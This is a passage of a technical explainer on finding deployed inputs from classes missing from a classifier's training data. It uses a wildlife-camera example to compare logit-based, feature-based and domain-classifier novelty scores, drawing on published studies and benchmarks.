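# Finding deployed inputs that belong to no known class and using them to diagnose a classifier

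## What an out-of-class input is and why a classifier does not report it

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its builders choose the list, collect labelled examples of every class on it, and adjust the program until its labels agree with theirs. These examples are the training inputs, and their classes are the known classes. Deployed inputs are the unlabelled inputs the program receives in use. Some of these may be out-of-class inputs, whose true class does not occur in the training data. The classifier still gives an out-of-class input a label from the list, and nothing in the output shows that this label is worse than the others.

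Suppose a conservation group runs motion-triggered cameras in a European forest, with a classifier for 20 species, including red fox, badger, roe deer and wild boar. Over a season the cameras return 10,000 images, and 200 of them show raccoon dogs, a species that moved into the area after the group had collected its training data. The raccoon dog is a new class because it occurs in the deployed inputs but not in the training inputs. Assume that an earlier filter has removed empty frames and images of hikers, which would also be out of class. The group has time to look at 100 images. If it picks them at random, it will find two raccoon dogs on average, and there is about a 13 percent chance that it will find none. The group needs a way to pick 100 images that include many more than two.

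### Why every input gets a known label

Most modern classifiers are neural networks. The network turns an image x into a list of numbers, called features, and from the features it computes one score for each known class, s_1 to s_20. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_20)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the 20 values sum to one, so the largest is at least 0.05. The classifier picks the species with the largest value as the label. Since the denominator has no twenty-first term for "none of these", the classifier assigns that option no probability and labels every input as one of the 20 species.

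The division also removes information about the overall level of the scores. Suppose there are only three classes, and an image gets the scores badger 2, fox 1, boar 0. Softmax returns 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose the scores are −8, −9 and −10, as might happen with a picture that resembles none of the three animals. Softmax returns the same three values, because a constant subtracted from every score cancels out of the fraction. So the 0.67 means that badger is the most likely answer if the picture shows one of the three animals, but softmax does not compute whether it does.

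Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, ran into this problem when his group built a classifier for freshwater insects. They built it because the mix of species in a stream indicates which pollutants have been in the water. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa, and the classifier reached about 90 percent accuracy, according to *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024). But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and the samples also contain leaves and trash. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) explains that this kind of training divides the space of all possible images into 54 regions. The classifier therefore always gives a twig or an insect of some other species one of the 54 names, and that wrong name goes into the species count.

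Such inputs do not reliably fall near the borders between regions, where they would get low probabilities. The Oregon group tested a rule that withheld the label whenever confidence was low. Dietterich reports that, at the setting where the two error rates were equal, the rule rejected a fifth of the insects from the 54 taxa and accepted a fifth of the novel objects, which he called unacceptable.

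The estimate dates from 2011, and networks have improved a great deal since, but the reason behind it remains. Training favours features that separate the known classes from each other. Features that would separate a raccoon dog from a badger bring no benefit when the training data contain no raccoon dogs. Dietterich and a colleague trained a network on six classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and used the other four as new classes. Most images of the new classes stayed near the centre of the feature space, away from the clusters of known classes. Others landed inside those clusters, and an image in the middle of a known class's cluster will get a high probability of belonging to that class. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of work on classifiers that must cope with unlisted classes, warns that uncertain is not the same as unknown, and that unknown inputs need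 not look uncertain.

*Learning and the Unknown* also judges the old idea of adding a twenty-first class called "other" insufficient. The training examples for "other" can only cover things that the people supplying them thought of.

### Other inputs that look strange or get the wrong label

An input is out of class when it belongs to none of the classifier's known classes, however ordinary or odd the picture looks. Several other kinds of input are easy to confuse with out-of-class inputs.

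| Kind of input | Wildlife-camera example | Is the true class on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-class input | A raccoon dog in good light, labelled badger | No |
| Known class in a new form | A red fox that has lost most of its fur to mange | Yes |
| Corrupted input | A roe deer behind condensation on the lens | Yes, but the image is damaged |
| Ambiguous input | The hindquarters of a deer at the edge of the frame, roe or red | Yes, but the picture does not settle which |
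| Ordinary error | A clear, typical badger, labelled wild boar | Yes |

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a new form of a known class from a new class. A dog in a raincoat is still a dog, however little it resembles the dogs in the training data, while a fox is out of class for a classifier of cats and dogs, even though it looks rather like a dog. The distinction depends on which classes the classifier has. In a 2021 talk, *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision*, Dietterich gives the example of a Chihuahua shown to a classifier whose only training dogs were beagles and golden retrievers. The Chihuahua is a new form of a known class if the classifier has a single "dog" class, but it is out of class if the classes are breeds.

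The kinds also overlap. A raccoon dog photographed through a fogged lens is both corrupted and out of class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred images from faulty cameras among the causes of changed data, and a failing camera can produce thousands of them. Some novelty is unrelated to the animal, such as a new feeding trough in the background. Dietterich calls this nuisance novelty and notes that natural images contain a lot of it.

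The hairless fox is the hardest case for anyone looking for new classes. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) lists the conditions under which a classifier's label is suspect: ambiguous features, noisy training labels nearby, few training data nearby, or a class missing from the training data. The fox meets the "few training data nearby" condition, and so do many raccoon dogs. Both can lie far from every training image, so distance alone cannot separate them. A zoologist can usually tell them apart at a glance, which is a good reason to have people examine such images.

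Ordinary errors matter because they can outnumber out-of-class inputs. If the camera classifier is right on 90 percent of the 9,800 images of known species, it mislabels 980 of them, compared with 200 mislabelled images of raccoon dogs. A method that is good at finding mistakes may therefore be poor at finding new species.

Many papers use "out-of-distribution" where the narrower term "out of class" would fit. Tamang and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for both the dog in the raincoat and the fox. A reader who sees a good result for out-of-distribution detection has to check which kind of input the method detected.

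### The deployed data as a mixture

Call the fraction of deployed inputs that belong to a new class the new-class share, α. In the camera example α is 200 / 10,000 = 0.02. The distribution of deployed inputs is then a mixture of two parts:

p_deployed(x) = (1 − α) p_known(x) + α p_new(x)

Here p_known describes the deployed images of the 20 known species, and p_new describes the images of raccoon dogs. Each deployed image is drawn from p_new with probability 0.02 and from p_known otherwise. Dietterich writes the same equation for what he calls aliens, but also assumes that the training inputs come from p_known.

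That assumption can easily fail in a forest, for example when snow falls, the group replaces its cameras with infrared models, or the fox population grows. Background shift is a change between training and deployment in the distribution of inputs from the known classes. It includes what Tamang and colleagues call covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right label for any given input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues use a standard example, a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Background shift also includes a change in how common each known species is.

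Background shift can exist before anything in the forest changes. Tamang and colleagues observe that people who assemble a set of handwriting samples may throw out illegible characters, although real writers produce them. A conservation group creates the same kind of gap when it discards blurred photographs while compiling training data.

The mixture equation holds with or without background shift, but under background shift the training inputs no longer represent p_known. Suppose that night pictures of a low, dark animal with a masked face make up 1 percent of the training images and 2.5 percent of the deployed images. Without background shift, the known species contribute 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 percentage points. The remaining 1.52 points must come from the raccoon dogs, so 1.52 / 2 = 76 percent of the raccoon-dog images are of this sort. But if the infrared cameras catch more badgers at night,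 the known species may account for the whole increase, and the raccoon dogs may all be in the daylight pictures. The counts are identical in the two cases, so only further assumptions or a person looking at the images can distinguish them. The same problem affects attempts to estimate α itself.

### Alarm, rejection and ranking

People who ask for a detector of new classes may want it for any of three purposes, and a method that works well for one can work badly for another.

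An alarm uses a whole batch of inputs to detect whether the stream has changed. Dietterich points out that this is easier than judging inputs one at a time, provided one can wait. A standard approach uses a statistical test to compare the most recent k inputs with the k before them, which delays detection by k inputs. Detection can still be hard when the new class is rare. In *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues print the distributions of confidence scores for six batches of 100 images and ask the reader to find the three that contain extra out-of-class images, at 3, 5 and 20 percent. This is hard by eye because the scores of known and unknown images overlap. In their tests, comparing the distributions automatically worked much better than tracking the average confidence. For the conservation group, however, an alarm would only establish that something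 has changed, without identifying any of the raccoon dogs.

Rejection means deciding, for each input, whether to use the classifier's label or withhold it. This requires a threshold, and a threshold that misses fewer novel inputs raises more false alarms. Dietterich trained an anomaly detector on images of the letters A and B and tested it on the whole alphabet. The detector had to reject half of the familiar letters to let through fewer than 5 percent of the unfamiliar ones. At those rates, the conservation group would catch 190 of its 200 raccoon dogs but would have to pick them out from among 4,900 images of known species.

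A ranking orders inputs for people to inspect by a novelty score, a number that is higher when an input is more likely to be out of class. The group sorts its 10,000 images by this score and looks at the top 100. It needs no threshold, and the order of the other 9,900 does not affect what it sees. Dietterich remarks that most applications of anomaly detection need only a ranking. Suppose the top 100 includes 40 raccoon dogs and the other 160 go undiscovered. Missing that many would be a bad failure in a car's safety system, but 40 is 20 times what a random draw of 100 images would be expected to contain, and enough for the conservation group to recognise the species.

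The ranking may also fail completely if all the raccoon dogs fall in the badger cluster. Dietterich (2025) credits deep learning and large pretrained vision models with major improvements in anomaly detection, but adds that no method can be guaranteed to detect all novelty. Finding no new species in the top 100 is therefore weak evidence that none has arrived.

### Where the problem comes from

Novelty detection, the oldest of these lines of work, starts from normal examples alone and looks for inputs that differ from them. In the early 1990s, Dean Pomerleau built a self-driving van whose network predicted the steering angle and, as a side task, reproduced the camera image. According to Dietterich, a poor reproduction suggested that the steering angle was unreliable. Around 2000, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues published a method that draws a boundary around most of the training data and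 treats anything outside it as novel.

Open-set recognition addresses the problem for classifiers with many known classes, which must label inputs from those classes correctly and reject the rest. Dietterich cites work on it from 2013 onwards. In that address, which he gave as president of the main American association for artificial intelligence, he also argued that no model of the world is complete, so a system will meet things its builders left out and should be able to detect them before it acts. He proposed an anomaly detector that examines every input before the classifier does. In the opening lecture of his 2021 course, he argued more broadly that every classifier should come with a model of its own competence.

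Anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection are closely related tasks, but the fields that study them developed separate vocabularies. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) brought the four tasks into a common framework, which Hodge and colleagues adopt for safety engineering.

The conservation group first computes a novelty score for each of the 10,000 images. Before relying on the score, the group tests it on species it can already identify, for example by leaving one of the 20 out of training and checking whether images of that species rank near the top. People then inspect the 100 highest-ranked images and record what each one shows. The group uses these records to diagnose the classifier, since a new species, a fogged lens and a hairless fox need different fixes.

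## Ranking with the classifier and its training data alone

The conservation group has a trained classifier and the labelled images it learned from. With these, the group can compute a novelty score for each of the 10,000 deployed images without looking at the others. Researchers have proposed dozens of such scores. Most start from either the 20 class scores, called logits, or the features the network uses to compute them.

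### Scores from the logits

Write s_1 to s_20 for the logits of an image x. Three common novelty scores are:

- Maximum softmax probability: 1 − max_k p(k | x)
- Maximum logit: −max_k s_k
- Energy: −log[exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_20)]

The minus signs make the score higher for less familiar images. Many papers leave them out and report a familiarity score instead. The group runs each image through the network, applies one of the formulas to the 20 logits and sorts the images by the result. This adds almost no computation, since the network already computes the logits to label an image.

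The table compares the scores on three invented images, for a classifier with three classes (badger, fox, boar). It omits the minus signs, so each score ranks the image with the lowest value in its column as most novel.

| Image | Logits | Largest softmax probability | Largest logit | Log-sum-exp (minus the energy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical badger | (9, 2, 1) | 0.999 | 9 | 9.00 |
| Raccoon dog | (3, −4, −5) | 0.999 | 3 | 3.00 |
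| Blurred animal, badger or fox | (9, 8.9, 1) | 0.525 | 9 | 9.64 |

Each of the raccoon dog's logits is 6 lower than the typical badger's, and softmax cancels this constant difference. Maximum softmax probability therefore gives the two images the same score, and it ranks the blurred animal, which belongs to a known class, as the most novel of the three. Maximum logit and energy both rank the raccoon dog as the most novel. The blurred animal ties with the typical badger on maximum logit, but energy ranks it as more familiar than the badger because energy combines all the logits and the blurred animal has two high ones. With 20 classes, combining the logits can raise the score above the maximum logit by as much as log 20, or about 3.

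### Scores from the features

A network usually computes hundreds or thousands of features and then reduces them to a few logits. Feature-based scores are designed to detect signs of novelty that this last step may discard.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the nearest known class, in units of the spread that is normal within a class. The group runs all its training images through the network once, computes the mean feature vector μ_k of each species, and computes one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a species and how the features vary together. For a deployed image with feature vector z, the novelty score is

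min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

Suppose there are only two uncorrelated features, with variances 4 and 0.25, and the badger mean is (4, 1). An image at (7, 1) is 3 away from the mean along the first feature, which varies a lot among badgers, so its score is 3²/4 = 2.25. An image at (4, 2.5) is only 1.5 away, but along the second feature, which hardly varies, so its score is 1.5²/0.25 = 9.

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. The group stores the feature vector of every training image, and a deployed image's novelty score is its distance to, say, the tenth-closest stored vector. This needs more memory and a search through the stored vectors for each image. In spaces with many dimensions, the score also suffers from hubness, which means that a few training images become near neighbours of many others, so an image of a new class can appear close to the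 known classes.

Other scores combine logits with features. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) splits the feature vector z into two perpendicular parts. One part lies along w, the weight vector for the predicted class, and determines that class's logit. The remainder has no effect on that logit. For example, if w = (1, 0, 0), a badger at z = (6, 2, 0) and a raccoon dog at z = (6, 0, 2) both get a badger logit of 6, but their remainders are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). CORE uses a cosine to measure how closely an input's remainder matches the typical direction of the remainders in the predicted class's training data. If the remainders of the training badgers mostly point along (0, 1, 0), the cosine is 1 for this badger and 0 for the raccoon dog. CORE then rescales the cosine and the log-sum-exp by their mean and standard deviation on the training data and adds them. An image gets a high novelty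 score when the sum is low.

Yang and colleagues argue that the right angle makes the two halves of CORE fail on different images. The right angle alone does not guarantee this, because perpendicular quantities can still rise and fall together across images, and the energy term depends on the weight vectors of all the classes. Their measurements support a weaker claim, since the correlations between the halves were 0.30 and 0.40 in the two cases they plotted.

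Computing time matters less to the conservation group than many papers imply. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) timed several scores on one graphics card, including the time to run the network. With a common type of network, a score based on logits took 0.59 milliseconds per image and a refined Mahalanobis score took 64.66, or about 6 seconds and 11 minutes for 10,000 images. Even the slower score is fast enough for ranking a season's photographs, though not for a car that has to react to each frame.

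### Missing familiar features

A raccoon dog gets low logits only if something in the network responds to it differently, and the network has never learned what a raccoon dog looks like. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, offer an explanation. Each logit is a weighted sum of features:

s_k = w_k1 z_1 + w_k2 z_2 + …

A feature is roughly a detector for some pattern, such as a striped face. A badger activates many features that have large positive weights for "badger". A raccoon dog activates fewer of them, so its sum is smaller. According to the hypothesis, the scores work mainly because familiar features are absent, and hardly at all because the network detects something new.

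The network that Dietterich and Guyer trained on six classes of CIFAR-10 fits this account. On average, images of the known classes activated about ten features above a certain threshold, and images of new classes activated about six. To find out which features respond to the object and which to its surroundings, they trained another network on eight kinds of object, such as trains and dogs, and blurred only the object in each photograph. A feature that weakened under the blur must depend on the object. They then took 857 images of seven new kinds of object and added up how much each type of feature had lowered the top logit. In the image with the highest novelty score, the loss of features that normally support the class lowered that logit by 6.2. Active features that count against the class, where a response to something new might have shown up, lowered it by 0.13. Across all 857 images,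 the missing supportive features explained virtually all the variation in the novelty score.

Hiding part of a known animal should therefore make it look novel. The blurred images allow a test of this using AUROC, the probability that a random image of a new class gets a higher novelty score than a random image of a known class. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dietterich and Guyer obtained 0.67 with intact images and 0.54 when they blurred only the known objects. So the conservation group should expect its 100 top-ranked images to include partly hidden known animals, such as badgers behind tree trunks.

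The hypothesis also suggests teaching the network more features. Dietterich and Guyer treated 10 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, as known and 10 others as new. A network trained on the 10 known classes reached an AUROC of 0.757 with the maximum logit as the score. When they also trained it on the remaining 80 classes, but ignored those 80 logits when computing the score, it reached 0.886. The conservation group could do the same with public photographs of animals that do not live in its forest.

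The evidence is more mixed for Dietterich and Guyer's further prediction that the maximum logit would outperform the Mahalanobis distance. They expected this because a logit uses only the features relevant to one class, while the distance applies one set of weights to all of them. In their tests, the maximum logit scored 0.883 against 0.597 for the distance on CIFAR-10, and 0.732 against 0.515 on a hard set of 1,000 new classes. But they used convolutional networks, an older design. In the CORE experiments, the distance also scored lower than the maximum logit on a convolutional network (0.636 against 0.822), but it scored higher on a Swin transformer, a newer design (0.879 against 0.852). Rescaling the feature vectors to length one improved the distance's performance on both networks. Rescaling removes the overall strength of activation, one of the main signs proposed in the hypothesis,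 so the direction of the feature vector must carry useful information too.

Scores that respond only to missing features will miss an image that has all the familiar features and something new besides. In *Going Beyond Familiar Features for Deep Anomaly Detection*, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) try to catch such images with a network whose whole computation on a given image reduces to a single set of weights. They treat the parts of the image that these weights don't account for as evidence of novelty. They add this evidence to a nearest-neighbour score and report up to 40 percent fewer missed anomalies on hard benchmarks. Their AUROC gains over the best earlier method are modest. On seven collections where the anomaly was a different kind of object, the results ranged from 0.3 points worse to 1.7 points better. The method requires a network built for the purpose, so the group could not apply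 it to its existing classifier.

### The case against these scores

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and argue that the whole approach is misconceived. Logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give, and feature-based scores measure whether the image's features lie far from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the image comes from a class outside the training data. The authors hold that better formulas cannot fix this, because training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes other classes.

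Their simplest experiment used a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which labelled 95 percent of images correctly. They then showed it dogs. Because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

To see how often this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier on the features to tell known images from new ones, using the correct answers, which no real user has. On hard collections even this "oracle" made errors, which they call irreducible. The word is a little too strong, since a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. But a score computed without examples of the new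 class is unlikely to do better than a classifier trained on them.

Features irrelevant to the comparison are a second source of error. When Li and colleagues used the new images to choose the most informative directions in feature space, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection of new images made the results worse on others, so the group cannot know which directions will reveal raccoon dogs until it has images of them.

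Uncertainty can mislead logit-based scores in two ways. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier's uncertainty about them is justified. AUROC fell to around 0.6 when only these photographs were compared with images of new classes. Classifiers can also be too confident on new images. They were as confident on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on ordinary known images. Across 14 networks, with a threshold that let through 95 percent of the known images, the logit-based scores let through more than 60 percent of the new ones on average. The scores did worse on a language model that sorts pairs of sentences by their logical relation, letting through more than 90 percent of the examples from two other datasets.

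Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies:

- **Adding an "other" class.** A network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.
- **Training the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images.** This improved the detection of most new classes. It also reduced accuracy by over 10 percent on altered images of known classes, a bad trade for cameras that will have to work in snow.
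- **Averaging over many plausible versions of the classifier.** Disagreement between versions shrinks as the training data grow, so the signal fades although new classes are as likely as before.
- **Modelling the density of the training data.** Low density under such a model means that an image is rare among known images, which is only part of what the group needs to know.

The last point follows from the mixture equation. The probability that a deployed image x belongs to a new class is

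p(new | x) = α p_new(x) / p_deployed(x)

so it depends on p_new, which the training data do not reveal. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single number in place of an image. Known inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and new inputs a bell curve around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the known data ranks inputs by their distance from 0. That wastes places at the top of the list on large negative numbers, which are nearly always known. Ranking by the number itself is better, but only someone who knows that the new inputs lie on the positive side would choose it.

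### When an unusual representation is still a useful sign

In the bell-curve example, the two rankings have AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.92. The density model orders most pairs correctly even though it uses the wrong quantity. Such scores can therefore still help in picking 100 images to look at, although the critique shows that they cannot be optimal or reliable in general.

For 40 of the top 100 images in the example to be raccoon dogs, the list must include 20 percent of the 200 raccoon dogs and only 60 of the 9,800 other images, or 0.6 percent. An image from the new class must therefore be about 33 times as likely to reach the top 100 as an image from a known class. The ranking can fall short of this if too few raccoon dogs have unusual features, as with the dogs that the network could not distinguish from cats, or if too many known animals have unusual features because they are half hidden,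 badly lit or mangy.

A score that misses 60 percent of new inputs when it flags 5 percent of known ones can still help with a ranking. At those rates, the conservation group would get 570 flagged images, 490 of known species and 80 of raccoon dogs. Raccoon dogs would make up 14 percent of the flagged images, seven times their share in a random draw. The group can't inspect all 570 images, and how many of the 80 fall within the first 100 depends on the top of the ranking, which has to be tested separately.

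The group can improve its chances by choosing a network trained on many kinds of image. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining on many classes generally helps, which is consistent with the CIFAR-100 experiment that added 80 classes, but they dispute that scale will solve the problem. Even with DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from the internet, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on new classes that resembled the known ones, and the best practical score's AUROC was lower still.

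They conclude that researchers should develop methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Such methods need some information about that distribution. The unlabelled deployed images provide some, and a domain classifier trained to distinguish them from the training images can use it.

### Familiar backgrounds

The features a classifier computes from a photograph describe the whole scene as well as the animal in it. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath study new objects that appear against familiar backgrounds. They use the Waterbirds dataset, where the task is to separate waterbirds from land birds and most waterbirds appear over water. A boat on water belongs to neither class, but a classifier that relies on water to predict "waterbird" will label the boat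 confidently, and a logit-based score will rank it as familiar.

Zhang and Ranganath varied the strength of the link between background and label in three datasets. As the link in the training data got stronger, maximum softmax probability got worse at detecting new objects on familiar backgrounds, sometimes falling to chance or below. New objects on new backgrounds were easier to detect. The performance of the Mahalanobis distance depended less on the strength of the link, but it was often poor at every strength because the features still contained information about the background.

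Wildlife cameras normally photograph new classes against familiar backgrounds. A fixed camera photographs the same stream for months, so a passing raccoon dog appears in front of that stream too. If nearly all the training images from that camera show badgers, the stream itself raises the badger logit. A benchmark whose new classes appear against new backgrounds will therefore overstate how well a score works in the forest.

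Zhang and Ranganath propose retraining the classifier with weights that remove the correlation between label and background. Each training image with label y and background b gets the weight p(y) / p(y | b). Suppose badgers and foxes each make up half of the training data, but 90 percent of the images from the stream show badgers. A badger at the stream gets the weight 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and a fox at the stream gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. With these weights, the stream is no longer evidence for either species. On Waterbirds, the reweighting raised the AUROC of the energy score from 0.821 to 0.869. Feature-based scores also needed a training penalty that removes background information from the features, and they improved less consistently.

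The method only works against backgrounds that someone has thought of, but it does not need detailed records. In one test, the outer border of each photograph worked about as well as a proper background label, and the conservation group has the camera's number for every image.

Cropping is an easier option. Dietterich and Guyer note that a familiar object can hide a new one in the same photograph, because it activates all the features that the score measures. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. Cropping to the animal also removes most of the stream, provided that the animal detector responds to a species that it, like the classifier, may not have seen.

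### How the scores compare

Most comparisons follow OpenOOD, a public benchmark that divides new classes into near and far by how closely they resemble the known classes. The raccoon dog is a near case because it is easily confused with a badger.

Two 2026 studies evaluate scores on ImageNet classifiers in this way, and each introduces a new one. Yang and colleagues propose CORE. Pasarkar and Dieng propose the Vendi Novelty Score, which measures how much a new image would increase the diversity of a class's training images. The image adds little diversity if its features point in the class's main direction and more if they point elsewhere. The score weights each class's result by the probability the classifier gives that class, so it too combines logits with features.

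The table gives AUROC, averaged over the near and the far collections in each study. Pasarkar and Dieng's figures are means over three networks, and Yang and colleagues' figures are for one Swin transformer.

| Score | Near, Pasarkar and Dieng | Far, Pasarkar and Dieng | Near, Yang and colleagues | Far, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.754 | 0.859 | – | – |
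| Energy | – | – | 0.821 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.670 | 0.872 | 0.779 | 0.871 |
| Mahalanobis, rescaled features | 0.793 | 0.918 | 0.880 | 0.900 |
| CORE | – | – | 0.889 | 0.919 |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 0.807 | 0.937 | – | – |

Each study's own score performed best in that study, and neither study tested the other's. Figures are comparable only within a study, because the two used different networks, different collections of new images and different forms of the Mahalanobis score. In both studies, every score does worse on near classes than on far ones. The nearest-neighbour score drops the most, so its results on far classes would overstate how well it works for the raccoon dog. On the hardest near collection in Pasarkar and Dieng's study, their own score reached 0.752 and the nearest-neighbour score 0.575.

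The order of the scores also changes with the network and the data. On CIFAR-100, plain energy did slightly better on near classes than CORE, at about 0.80 against 0.78. In the CORE tests on a vision transformer, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.448, worse than chance, with only 1 percent of the training images, and 0.778 with all of them. CORE hardly changed, because it needs only one average direction per class. The conservation group can't tell from published tables which score will work best on its cameras, but it can compute several in an afternoon and compare them on species it left out of training.

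A vision-language model, trained on images with captions, can also score novelty without any training photographs of the 20 species, a method called zero-shot scoring. The group writes down the 20 names, the model converts the names and each photograph into vectors in a common space, and a photograph that lies close to none of the names gets a high novelty score. Neither of the two 2026 comparisons includes this method, so they don't show how it ranks against the scores in the table. Its advantage is the model's very broad training, which may well have included captioned photographs of raccoon dogs. If the group suspects a particular species, it can also add that name to the list. But the score still measures familiarity, and a raccoon dog may lie close enough to "badger" to escape notice.

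These benchmarks all mix new classes with clean images of known ones, but a season of deployed images also contains condensation, snow and pairs of animals. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues built BROAD, a benchmark that tests the same scores on other kinds of unusual image. It includes photographs degraded by blur, noise, snow or brightness, and photographs that contain two known classes. The table shows how well three scores separated each kind from ordinary ImageNet images, measured by AUROC, first for a vision transformer and then for a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

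| Score | New classes | Degraded images | Two known classes in one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.906 / 0.673 | 0.786 / 0.867 | 0.719 / 0.675 |
| Energy | 0.955 / 0.738 | 0.838 / 0.911 | 0.713 / 0.616 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 / 0.723 | 0.833 / 0.752 | 0.634 / 0.389 |

Guille-Escuret and colleagues want a detector that catches all five kinds of image in BROAD, and they see the uneven results as a weakness. To address it, they fitted a statistical model to several scores together. On the transformer, this model averaged 0.844 over the five kinds, compared with 0.776 for the best single score. It did not improve on the Mahalanobis distance for new classes.

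A strong response to degraded images is a drawback for someone looking for a new species. With the ResNet-50, energy separated heavily degraded photographs from normal ones better than it separated new classes from known ones. If the group's classifier behaves the same way and one lens fogs up for a week, foggy pictures of roe deer could take most of the 100 places.

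## Ranking by comparing deployed inputs with training inputs

Every score described so far depends only on the deployed image being scored and on the training data or the classifier. A raccoon dog image gets the same energy whether it is the only one in the season or one of 200. But the conservation group has all 10,000 deployed images, including those of the new class, and can compare them with the training images. If there is no background shift, any kind of picture that makes up a larger share of the deployed images than of the training images must include images of the new class.

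Looking for such a surplus changes which images rank high. A distance-based score ranks foxes made hairless by mange as novel. If mange was just as common when the group collected its training data, these foxes form no surplus and rank no higher than other foxes. A raccoon dog can look ordinary and still rank high, because pictures like it have become more common.

### Training a domain classifier

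The group can build a domain classifier, which tells deployed inputs from training inputs, without any new labels:

1. Draw 10,000 training images to match the 10,000 deployed ones, and ignore their species labels. Images that the species classifier did not learn from are best, because a network's features can differ between images it has learned from and images it has not.
2. Crop, resize and compress both sets in the same way. Otherwise the domain classifier may separate them by file format.
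3. Label every training image 0 and every deployed image 1.
4. Split the 20,000 images at random into five parts. Train a domain classifier on four parts and use it to score the fifth. Do this five times, leaving out a different part each time.
5. Sort the deployed images by d, the probability the domain classifier gives that an image is deployed, and look at the top 100.

The fourth step ensures that every deployed image gets its score from a model that did not train on it. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, warn that a large network can memorise the known-class images in the unlabelled data and assign them to the other class. Here, each deployed badger image carries the label 1, and a network that memorised these labels would give a d near 1 to nearly every deployed image it trained on, making the ranking useless. Wildlife cameras often take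 several near-identical photographs in a burst, so the group should keep each burst within one part. Otherwise, the model will have trained on near-copies of some of the images it scores.

The domain classifier can be small, for example a logistic regression on features from a large pretrained network. Those features are a better choice than the species classifier's own, which may place a raccoon dog among the badgers, in which case the domain classifier can't separate the two animals.

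### From d to the probability of a new class

With equal sample sizes, a perfect domain classifier gives

d(x) = p_deployed(x) / [p_deployed(x) + p_train(x)]

where p_train is the distribution of the training images. Rearranging gives p_train(x) / p_deployed(x) = (1 − d) / d. Without background shift, p_train is the same as p_known. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a deployed image x shows a known species is (1 − α) p_known(x) / p_deployed(x), so

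P(new | x) = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − d) / d

For α = 0.02, an image with d = 0.5 has a probability of 1 − 0.98 × 1 = 0.02 of showing a raccoon dog, the same as an image drawn at random. An image with d = 0.8 belongs to a kind that is four times as common among the deployed images as among the training images, so its probability is 1 − 0.98 × 0.25 = 0.755. The lowest value a perfect domain classifier can give is 0.98 / 1.98, or about 0.495, where P(new) is zero. A real classifier will give some images lower values because of estimation error, and for these the formula returns a negative number.

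For any α, P(new) rises whenever d rises, so ranking by d gives the same order as ranking by P(new). The group can therefore rank the images without knowing how many raccoon dogs there are. Near the top of the list, P(new) itself also depends little on α. For example, if α were 10 percent instead of 2 percent, an image with d = 0.8 would have a P(new) of 0.775.

The formula agrees with the earlier count of night pictures showing masked faces, whose share rose from 1 to 2.5 percent. For these pictures, d = 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.714 and P(new) = 0.608. Raccoon dogs accounted for 1.52 of the 2.5 percentage points, which is the same fraction. In the example with two bell curves, a domain classifier would find the better of the two rankings, because it can learn from the deployed inputs which side the new ones lie on.

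With n training images and m deployed images, the fraction (1 − d) / d must be multiplied by m / n. If the group used 50,000 training images, m / n would be 0.2, and d = 0.5 would give P(new) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.80, compared with 0.02 when m = n. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) credits this rescaling to Charles Elkan and Keith Noto, who published it in 2008.

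### Estimating the new-class share

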